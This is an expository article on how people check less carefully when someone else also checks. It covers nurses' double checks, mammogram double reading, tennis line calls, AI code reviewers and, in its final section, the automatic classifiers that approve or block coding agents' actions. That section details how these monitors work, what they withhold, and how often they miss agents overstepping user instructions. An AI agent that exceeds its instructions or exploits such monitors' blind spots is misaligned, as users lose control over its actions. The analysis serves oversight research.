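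How responsible people feel also may not reliably predict how much effort they make. The students who worked after the robot said they felt as responsible as those who worked alone, but they found fewer of the defects the robot had missed.

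## Double checks in hospitals, breast screening and tennis

Cymek used blurred images to record where checkers looked. Researchers on hospital wards and tennis courts cannot do this and mostly count errors, which makes loafing harder to identify.

### Double checks on a children's ward

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues that hospitals should stop requiring two nurses to check each dose. The argument rests partly on a 2021 observational study by Westbrook's team at Macquarie University. Trained observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney while they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared each dose with the patient's record to find errors.

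Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses completed a double check for more than 93% of them. Only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. Nearly all the others were primed, for example by one nurse telling the other the name of the drug.

There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete double check. These rates are high partly because the researchers also counted departures from hospital policy and from the manufacturer's instructions. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the data are consistent with a useful benefit, no benefit or some harm.

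The comparison group had only 231 doses, and nurses do not skip checks at random. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, nurses were less likely to double check when they were busy, when they knew the drug well and when the risk seemed low. Nurses probably make more errors when they are busy and fewer with familiar drugs, so the unchecked doses could have been more or less error-prone to begin with. Statistical adjustment corrects only for differences that the observers recorded.

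Nobody measured how carefully either nurse looked. The lack of benefit could come from loafing, from the second nurse accepting what the first said, or from both nurses sharing a wrong idea about a drug. Some errors also happen after the check, such as when a nurse injects a correctly prepared dose too fast.

Nurses also chose to double check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. These had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for the rest, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower, a statistically significant difference. A nurse who asks for help because of a doubt gives the colleague a reason to look hard that a routine request does not. But nurses were more likely to ask when they were not multitasking and after six in the evening, so calmer conditions may explain some of the difference.

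Westbrook also cites a 2024 study by Leah Konwinski and colleagues in which an American children's intensive care unit moved from double to single checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and nearly 38,000 doses, reported errors, deaths and length of stay did not change significantly. A double check took 9.7 minutes on average, compared with 1.9 for a single check. But the error count depended on staff reports, and nurses who check less may notice fewer errors.

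Earlier research does not settle whether double checking reduces medication errors. Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three linked double checking to fewer errors, one found no link and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

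### One nurse against two

Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking in a simulated emergency with planted errors. Random assignment kept the nurses' own choices from distorting the comparison. According to ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, single checking caught the wrong dose in 9% of cases and double checking in 33%. Single checking caught the wrong vial in 54% of cases and double checking in 100%.

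Two independent checkers who each caught 9% of dosing errors would together catch about 17%, and two who each caught 54% of wrong vials would catch 79%. The pairs caught more than this in both cases, so there is no sign of lost effort in the trial. But the dosing result is based on small numbers, as two of 22 single-check pairs and seven of 21 double-check pairs caught the error. Talking also did harm in some pairs, where the second nurse hurried the first or wrongly reassured a colleague who had voiced a concern.

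Westbrook, McMullan, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking*, ran a larger trial that tested independent checks and looked for loafing directly. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs to prepare sets of drugs in which the researchers had planted errors. Each pair used both single-checking and independent double-checking, in random order. The last column of the table applies the formula for two independent checkers to the single-check rate.

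| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Two checkers who each keep the single rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |

Double checking therefore produced about half the gain that two fully careful and independent nurses would have produced. Reduced effort could explain the shortfall, but so could a moderate tendency for both nurses to miss the same errors (a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses).

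Experienced nurses got most of the possible gain from double checking, and those with less than five years' experience got none. The difference between single and double checking among the less experienced nurses could easily have been due to chance, so the trial does not show that a second check made them worse.

To isolate loafing, the researchers compared each nurse's catch rate when checking alone with their rate as first checker in a pair. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors alone than as first checker, which implies that their rate fell from 73% to roughly 58% when they knew a colleague would check after them. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. That figure must describe individual nurses, because pairs together caught more errors than single nurses did.

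This is the clearest sign of loafing by first checkers in a realistic task. In Cymek's laboratory searches, by contrast, first checkers in blinded pairs did no worse than people working alone. The nurses knew their partner was a trained professional and had a complicated job, both of which make loafing more likely. They also worked under both arrangements, so some may have saved their effort for the solo rounds.

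An independent check added about five minutes for each set of drugs, and nurses said it was not feasible on a busy ward. Westbrook and colleagues would rather improve single checking and let the nurse decide whether to get a second check. ECRI's article defends independent double checks for selected uses. Both sources reject a blanket rule. The trial supports a second check mainly where an error could do serious harm and the nurses are experienced, though hospitals usually assume that junior staff need the help.

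Double checks can also fail completely under pressure. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses made 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong but did not recognise the mistake.

### What nurses say about sharing responsibility

Health professionals have described the problem for years. *Double checking medicines* (2008) draws on 40 interviews at a hospital in northern England, in which staff talked about deferring to senior colleagues, checking automatically, lacking time and feeling less responsible.

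Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals. About half agreed that a double check shares responsibility, and 95% found it reassuring that a colleague would check dangerous drugs they had prepared. Only 15% said they sometimes relied too much on the second person, but 30% said some colleagues did, perhaps because people notice loafing more easily in others than in themselves.

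Nurses who find double checks reassuring do not necessarily make less effort. Two-thirds of the Swiss nurses said that they were especially vigilant when a drug required a double check, because they took the requirement as a sign that the drug was dangerous. On the other hand, Schwappach and colleagues cite a hospital where nurses strongly opposed a move to single checking but said 18 months later that single checking made them feel more confident and accountable. Both findings are self-reports, so they do not show what the nurses did.

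In one of the focus groups that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, nurses said they were more likely to double check when they had less confidence in the other nurse, which resembles social compensation. In another study, junior nurses hesitated to ask seniors to check, for fear of annoying them or seeming to doubt their expertise.

Hospitals often don't make clear what an independent check means. In *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. Of these, 63% asked for independent checks, but only 26% explained how to carry one out or why independence matters. One medication safety officer worried that "each person relies more on the other person's check than their own".

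Telling nurses to follow the rule has not reliably helped. In a Malaysian neonatal unit that Zhao and colleagues describe, the share of dose calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79% to 5% after lectures, posters and a new written procedure, mainly because no second nurse was free. An American rehabilitation hospital raised the share of insulin doses with a recorded double check from 35% to 72% by giving nurses stickers to sign, but a nurse can sign without checking carefully.

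### Two radiologists and one mammogram

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, while one reader is usual in the United States. *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) pooled 17 comparisons of single and double reading. Double reading found more cancers but also recalled more women for further tests. When disagreements were settled by arbitration, such as a third opinion, double reading found modestly more cancers than single reading (confidence interval 2% to 15%) and recalled fewer women.

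A small gain could have causes other than readers relaxing, such as tiredness making both readers miss cancers at the same point in a batch. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms*, tested this with 1.2 million women in England by having the second reader go through some batches in the opposite order. This made no difference to the number of cancers found.

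*Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity* (Klompenhouwer and colleagues, 2015) compared blinded and non-blinded second reading in the Netherlands. Radiologists switched between the two methods each month, over 87,487 screens, and the programme recalled a woman if either reader thought it necessary.

| Measure | Blinded | Nonblinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% |
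| False alarms | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 83% | 76% |

Recall, false alarm and catch rates were all higher under blinding, and these differences were statistically significant, but the difference in cancers per 1,000 screens was not. Second readers who saw the first verdict may have searched less, or seen a suspicious area and deferred to a colleague who had passed it. Their lower false alarm rate resembles the caution of second checkers in Cymek's nonblinded letter search, but the Dutch study did not record how long or how thoroughly anyone looked.

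### An AI as one of the readers

Screening programmes have begun to replace some human readings with AI. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software scored each woman's images for risk. One radiologist read the images with low and intermediate scores, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the scores. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images without AI, as usual.

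*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) covers about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% fewer readings. False alarm rates were almost equal, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% in the control group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers et al., 2026) also counts cancers found between screening rounds. With these included, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers and standard double reading caught 73.8%.

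If the radiologists relaxed because the software was also reading the images, the software more than compensated for it. The trial cannot show whether they relaxed, because radiologists in the control group also shared the work, with a second radiologist, and no group had one radiologist reading every image alone without AI. The researchers counted readings but did not time them.

Eisemann and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*, followed 463,094 women at German screening centres, where radiologists could choose to use software that tagged some examinations as normal. Radiologists spent less time on the tagged examinations. They still found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and their recall rate was slightly lower with it. Because the radiologists chose when to use the software, the two groups of women may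 have differed in ways that statistical adjustments did not remove.

Saving this time is sensible if the tag is accurate. The software also alerted radiologists to look again when they had judged an examination normal but it had rated the examination highly suspicious. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Because such an alert arrives after the radiologist has decided, it cannot reduce the effort of the first look unless the radiologist has come to rely on it.

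*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower et al., 2023) describes a study that used AI as an independent reader alongside two radiologists to check the images of 55,581 women. One radiologist and the software together found 261 cancers, while the two radiologists found 250. But the first radiologist always knew that a second would read the same images, so the result shows what the software can add to a radiologist's ordinary work. A radiologist whose only partner is the software might work differently.

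In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 examinations with and without AI support. Average reading time hardly changed, at about half a minute. With AI, the radiologists looked at a smaller part of the breast, spent longer on the areas that contained a lesion, and were more accurate overall. This shift in attention helps when the software marks the right places but could hurt when it overlooks a cancer. Half of the women had cancer, so the radiologists had far more reason to search than in routine screening.

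Radiologists do follow software that is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists an AI's suggested rating for each of 50 mammograms. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The main problem here is seeing the answer first, which could mislead a radiologist who is trying as hard as ever.

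### Umpires whose mistakes appear on a screen

Line umpires in tennis have less than a second to judge whether a ball landed in or out. From 2006, players at top tournaments could challenge a limited number of calls. Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from several cameras, then showed on a stadium screen where the ball had landed, and this result replaced the umpire's call.

A tennis umpire has less reason to concentrate when players can have bad calls corrected. Almog, Gauriot, Page and Martin (2024), in *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, compared umpires' calls before and after players gained this option and found that the overall mistake rate fell. Umpires called more balls in, so they called fewer good balls out but more out balls in. They made more mistakes than before on serves that landed very close to the line.

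The economists explain the shift with a model in which an umpire has limited attention and dislikes being overruled. They estimate that, under Hawk-Eye review, umpires cared 37% more about avoiding a wrong "out" call. A wrong "out" stops the rally, and if the replay shows the ball was in, everyone can see the umpire spoiled the point. After a wrong "in" call, the rally continues unless a player stops to challenge it.

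The overall improvement is consistent with people loafing less when their individual work is identified or they get feedback on it. A successful challenge corrects one umpire's call in front of thousands of people. In the Berlin control room, people also kept up their effort when they expected individual feedback. A nurse's mistake is much less visible when a colleague quietly corrects the syringe, and a radiologist may never learn that the other reader found a cancer they missed.

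The study compares two periods, so better training or better umpires could account for part of the fall in mistakes, though they would not obviously explain a shift towards calling balls in. The economists inferred umpires' attention from their calls because nobody can measure it directly. The result suggests that when corrections are public, checkers will try hardest to avoid the errors that embarrass them most, which may not be the most harmful ones. For example, a nurse embarrassed by raising false alarms might start to let doubtful doses through.

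### Planted errors as a remedy

Airports create similar accountability without an audience by planting fake weapons in X-ray images, a practice called threat image projection. Besides making threats less rare, this lets screeners learn immediately whether they caught the planted item, and each screener gets a personal score.

The laboratory evidence for making targets less rare is good. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that volunteers looking for tools among other objects missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced later misses but increased false alarms. The volunteers were not airport screeners and worked alone, so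 these experiments support using planted threats to counter inattention to rare targets, but they do not test whether planted threats prevent loafing between two checkers.

Hospitals can test checkers by planting errors in simulations, as Westbrook and McMullan's team did, but they could not safely leave wrong drugs on a ward. Screening programmes can test radiologists more easily, by adding old mammograms with known cancers to their lists.

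### A law that requires two checkers

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, whoever uses an AI system to identify people remotely, for example by matching a face from a street camera to a database, may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, and these authorities are likely to be among the main users. The rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move that date to 2 December 2027. The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but the article does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's verdict. According to the Act's preamble, it could be enough for the system to log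 the two verifications automatically. Such a log would not show how carefully either person had compared the faces.

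## Human code review after an AI reviewer is added

In most software teams, a programmer who wants to change the shared code submits the change as a pull request. A colleague reads it, comments on any problems, and approves it or asks for revisions. Many teams have added an AI reviewer, a language model that usually comments within minutes, before the colleague reads the change.

The colleague is then a second checker who can see the first one's findings, as in the nonblinded experiments described earlier. But the author often fixes what the AI reviewer found before the colleague starts reading, so the colleague may have fewer errors left to find. The author also checks the code, knowing that the AI reviewer and the colleague will look at it afterwards.

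Software projects record every comment and approval, so researchers can study hundreds of thousands of reviews. These records don't show how closely reviewers read the code, because a reviewer who studies a change for an hour and finds nothing leaves the same approval as one who approves it without looking.

### Copilot's reviewer in open-source projects

GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, introduced its Copilot reviewer in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began to receive Copilot reviews with 1,902 who never did, over the two years to February 2026. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project accepts.

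Maintainers adopted the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each adopter's work with the change over the same months among people who had not adopted it. This comparison controls for lasting differences between busy and quiet maintainers and for anything that affected everyone in a given month, but not for changes that coincided with adoption. For example, some maintainers may have turned the tool on because pull requests were starting to pile up.

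After adoption, comments per pull request rose by about 14%, and pull requests reviewed per maintainer rose by about 10%. Maintainers who relied on Copilot to do their checking might comment less, but the study defines its first measure as review comments per pull request that the maintainer checked, which leaves unclear whether Copilot's own comments count. If they do, maintainers may have written fewer comments even though the total rose. Reviewing more pull requests in the same hours would also leave maintainers less time for each. The researchers did not measure reading time or missed defects.

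Pull requests from human accounts were also smaller, with 14% fewer added lines and 34% fewer files touched. The number of these pull requests rose sharply in the first month after adoption and later fell below the comparison group's level, while the number from automated accounts kept rising. A smaller change needs less reading, so a shorter review of it may be just as careful.

At any given moment, a human's pull request was about 4% more likely to be merged, or accepted into the code, if it had a Copilot review. Xu and colleagues interpret faster merging as greater efficiency, but maintainers would also merge faster if they trusted Copilot and read less.

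### Three projects at an appliance maker

An earlier study, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024), counted human comments separately from bot comments. It examined 4,335 pull requests from three projects at the appliance company Beko, which began using a review bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in late 2023. Of these, 1,568 were submitted after the bot arrived. Human comments fell from 0.31 to 0.28 per pull request, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bot averaged 3.65 comments per pull request, so a combined count would have risen sharply.

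| Project | Human comments per pull request, before and after | Average time to close, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| E-commerce portal | 0.14, 0.29 | 2 h 48 min, 4 h 38 min |
| Management platform | 0.37, 0.08 | 6 h 6 min, 3 h 7 min |
| AI solutions hub | 0.50, 0.49 | 20 h 22 min, 30 h 51 min |
| All three | 0.31, 0.28 | 5 h 52 min, 8 h 20 min |

The small overall change combines a significant rise in comments on the e-commerce portal with a significant fall on the management platform. Reviewers of the management platform wrote about four-fifths fewer comments, and its pull requests closed in half the time, which is consistent with reviewers relying on the bot. But pull request authors across the three projects marked 74% of the bot's comments as resolved, so reviewers may have found less to say. The study compared each project only with its own past, so it cannot separate the bot's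 effect from other changes.

One of the 22 employees surveyed worried that reviewers might assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". Readers in Pennycook's experiments drew a similar conclusion about headlines that carried no warning. AI reviewers have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so people have better grounds for trusting them and more reason to check less carefully themselves.

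### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026, when output per developer reached about twice its earlier level. By then, the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

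| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals doubled. If the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21% while the total grew 3.1-fold, the number with a human comment still rose by about two-thirds. The number of reviewers grew by a similar proportion, so each reviewer seems to have commented on as many pull requests as before, with the additional ones going to silent approvals and the AI reviewer. Reviewers with a fixed amount of time would show this pattern even if they did not trust the AI.

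Management also made some of these decisions. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Because no human was supposed to read these pull requests, they lowered human coverage even if reviewers put in as much effort as before.

Reviewers do not seem to have scrutinized AI-written code less than other code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

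The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet.

The formula for two checkers gives a rough idea of how good the AI reviewer has to be for the company to catch as many defects as before. Suppose a human reviewer catches half of the defects in a change, human and AI reviewers miss defects independently, and whether a change gets a human review is unrelated to whether it gets an AI one. The AI reviewer then has to find about 23% of the defects in the changes it reads. If the remaining human reviews became hastier and caught only a quarter of the defects, it would have to find about 46%. About 90% of the company's pull requests were AI-written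 by the end, so the AI reviewer would have to do better still if it tended to miss the mistakes that an AI author makes.

### Fewer comments per line

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for signs of declining attention in 2,135 open-source repositories belonging to organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Throughout, a human other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no detectable AI use. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the monthly review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

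The gap in human review rates between AI-written and other changes disappears when the researchers weight each repository by its number of regular contributors. In June 2026, for example, humans reviewed 71% of AI-written changes and 79% of others when every pull request counted equally, but 78% of both with the weighting.

A gap in human review rates can appear even when no project treats AI-written code differently. Suppose a project with 50 contributors reviews 80% of both its ordinary and its AI-written changes, and a project with five contributors reviews 50% of both. The large project merges 900 ordinary changes and 100 AI-written ones, and the small project merges 100 of each. Counting every change equally, humans reviewed 77% of the ordinary changes and 65% of the AI-written ones. Weighting each project by its number of contributors gives 77% for both. The real gap could similarly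 come from a few small teams that merge many AI-written changes and review only a small share of their changes of either kind.

Among pull requests that a human reviewed, comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 46% of the early-2024 rate where no AI use was detectable, and to 36% where the change was AI-written. Much of this drop comes from larger changes. Dividing the published totals shows that the average reviewed change without detectable AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1. AI-written changes averaged about 770 lines and also drew about 1.1 comments each.

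Some AI coding tools leave no trace in the record, so the group without detectable AI use probably also contains AI-written code. Long changes can also include generated files that need little reading.

The review rate fell furthest for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Humans reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. But in repositories that were active throughout the study, the June 2026 figure was 44%, so much of the decline came from projects that joined the data later. Bodkin and colleagues did not compare projects with and without an AI reviewer, so their figures cannot show whether AI review caused any of these declines.

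Another analysis, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), found that human review of agent-written code increased. Over half of merged pull requests written by AI agents had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen close to 14%, the usual figure for human-written ones. For 40% of the agent-written changes, though, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had prompted the agent. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

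### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others. Of those who answered questions about using AI for review, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. By contrast, few of the Swiss nurses surveyed about double checks admitted to relying too much on a partner.

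About 41% of reviewers also felt pushed to review faster at least half the time, a pressure unrelated to trust in AI. Compared with before people began writing code with AI, 47% said their reviews were more often less thorough than they wanted, and 19% said this happened less often.

People who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. The interviews suggest that heavy workloads lead people to use AI, so reviewers may rely on it because they have too much to read.

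Some interviewees complained about authors who submit code they have not read and leave colleagues to find the problems. Among survey respondents, 49% said that authors were unable to explain their own changes more often than before, and 26% said less often. This resembles loafing by a first checker who knows that others will look later. However, the survey did not find a significant rise in problems that the author should have caught. The interviewees reviewed far more code than most respondents, which may be why they noticed more carelessness.

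Distrust can make reviewers check more carefully. One developer used to check trusted colleagues' work less closely, but now scrutinizes every pull request equally, "as if an intern has written the code". This is close to social compensation, prompted here by doubts about how much of the work the author did.

In the survey, 71% said their reviews now focused more on higher-level concerns such as design and purpose. If the AI reviewer handles small defects well, it may be sensible for human reviewers to comment on them less. But 54% said that its comments missed important issues at least half the time. These figures are self-reports from the 9% of invited developers who responded.

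### Reliance, volume or different submissions

Increased workload is the best-supported explanation for reduced human scrutiny. At the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load doubled while the number of changes they commented on stayed the same, and survey respondents elsewhere described similar pressure. Workload cannot explain all of the reduction, because the company also chose to let some changes through without human review.

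The evidence that reviewers rely on the AI is more direct but more limited, consisting of reviewers' own worries and one project at Beko where comments fell sharply. Laboratory results make reliance plausible. In Cymek and Manzey's simulated plant, busy people made less effort when their partner was highly reliable, and a reviewer with their own code to write is in a similar position. Reliance and volume also reinforce each other, since a reviewer with a long queue gains more from trusting the AI.

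Changes in what people submit make all the counts harder to interpret. Human pull requests became smaller after Copilot's reviewer arrived, but at the company with the doubling target, the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Authors who fix the AI reviewer's findings before human review also leave colleagues less to comment on. Comments could fall because the code is cleaner or rise because it is worse. Volume probably accounts for most of the decline at the company, and reliance on the AI reviewer for some of it, but nobody has measured how much.

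### Separating the explanations

A company could separate reduced effort by human reviewers from changes in the code by hiding the AI reviewer's comments on a random selection of pull requests. It would have to choose the pull requests after submission, so that authors could not prepare them differently, and freeze the code until the human review was finished, so that authors could not fix anything first. Human reviewers would then see the same kind of code whether or not the AI's comments were visible.

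One group of reviewers would get no AI review and know it, and a second would see the AI reviewer's comments as usual. A third group would be told that the AI had reviewed the change, but would see its comments only after finishing their own review. If the third group read less closely than the first, knowing about the other checker must have caused it. Any difference between the second and third groups would come from the comments themselves.

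To measure the effect of volume, the company could randomly give some reviewers in each group a shorter queue. If the AI's presence reduced reviewers' effort only when their queues were long, shortening the queues would help more than hiding the AI's comments.

Comment counts would be a poor outcome measure, and reading time would be better. The best measure would be the share of planted defects that human reviewers catch, much as airport screeners are tested with fake weapons. This would need a safeguard to keep the planted defects from reaching users.

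When teams adopt an AI reviewer at different times, existing records can also help show whether human reviewers reduce their effort, provided researchers count human comments separately from the AI's and track each reviewer's workload. Pull requests that are open when the AI reviewer is added would be especially useful, because their authors wrote them without expecting an AI review.

Interviews can reveal whether somebody understood a change they approved. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for selected pieces of work at AI companies, who would have little notice and no AI help. A failed audit would halt any release that depended on the work until the team showed that it understood the work. Bodkin and colleagues expect developers to check their code more closely if they might have to explain it. This fits the control room experiments,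 in which people kept checking when they expected individual feedback. No company has tried these audits yet.

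## Permission prompts and automatic safety checks in coding agents

Reviewing finished code can usually stop a bad change before it does harm, but a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, can do harm while it is working. It might delete a folder, publish a password or alter a live database, and a later review cannot always undo the damage. Companies that make these agents have therefore asked users to approve risky actions in advance. During 2026 the companies began to replace most of these requests with an automatic check.

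### How a filter replaces the prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally stopped for approval before every file change and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). The user saw the command and could approve it, refuse it, or tell the program to stop asking about similar commands. Users who found this tiresome could turn the prompts off, which removed the check, or run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do but needs new settings for each new capability.

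In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which replaces the user's approval with a safety filter. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately because the user can inspect and reverse them later. For shell commands, web requests and most other actions, a second AI model, called a classifier, first decides whether to allow or block each one.

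The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it considers the action again, reasoning step by step. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. The second step also lets through more of the dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped the user's instructions, the quick check missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

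The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages, so the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision and instructions on a hostile web page cannot reach it. This resembles a blinded double check. The classifier did worse on the overstepping cases when Anthropic tried giving it the withheld material.

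When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. The user therefore starts checking again just when the agent has repeatedly tried actions the classifier rated as dangerous.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox and needs approval to do anything outside it. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for its automatic check, describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". A separate agent answers the approval requests, and the sandbox stays the same. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, this reviewer sees the main agent's visible messages and command output, and it can look up missing information. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

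Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed approval, which would have meant 720 prompts for users under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found another way forward after four of the denials, which left three for a person to decide.

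Other companies have adopted the same design. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a classifier in the code editor Cursor that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Users are interrupted in about 7% of chats. Cursor turns the classifier on by default for new users. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan.

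### What approval rates show

Anthropic defended making auto mode the default with usage data. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in Anthropic's earlier article, but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

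A high approval rate does not prove that users are inattentive. If users should refuse one prompt in 100, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of prompts, and a user who never read them would approve 100%. In OpenAI's example, the automatic reviewer approved 99% of the requests it received, and users of Claude Code refuse a larger share than the reviewer did. People also have more reasons to reject a plan than a permission prompt. A developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, but will rarely have a preference about how the agent lists the files in a folder.

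Users may also approve a dangerous command because they cannot tell what it will do. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it allows everything in the script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt had not given the user enough information, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.

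In *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. About 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so a person who clicks through routine prompts may still examine a riskier one.

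Settings give clearer evidence of how much users check. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node script, which is close to allowing everything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command that began with "python".

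In a quarter of Claude Code sessions, the user had already stopped checking individual commands, so a new filter could not make them check less carefully. In the rest, the filter's effect depends on how many dangerous commands the user was catching, which only a test with known dangerous commands can measure.

### One dangerous command per session

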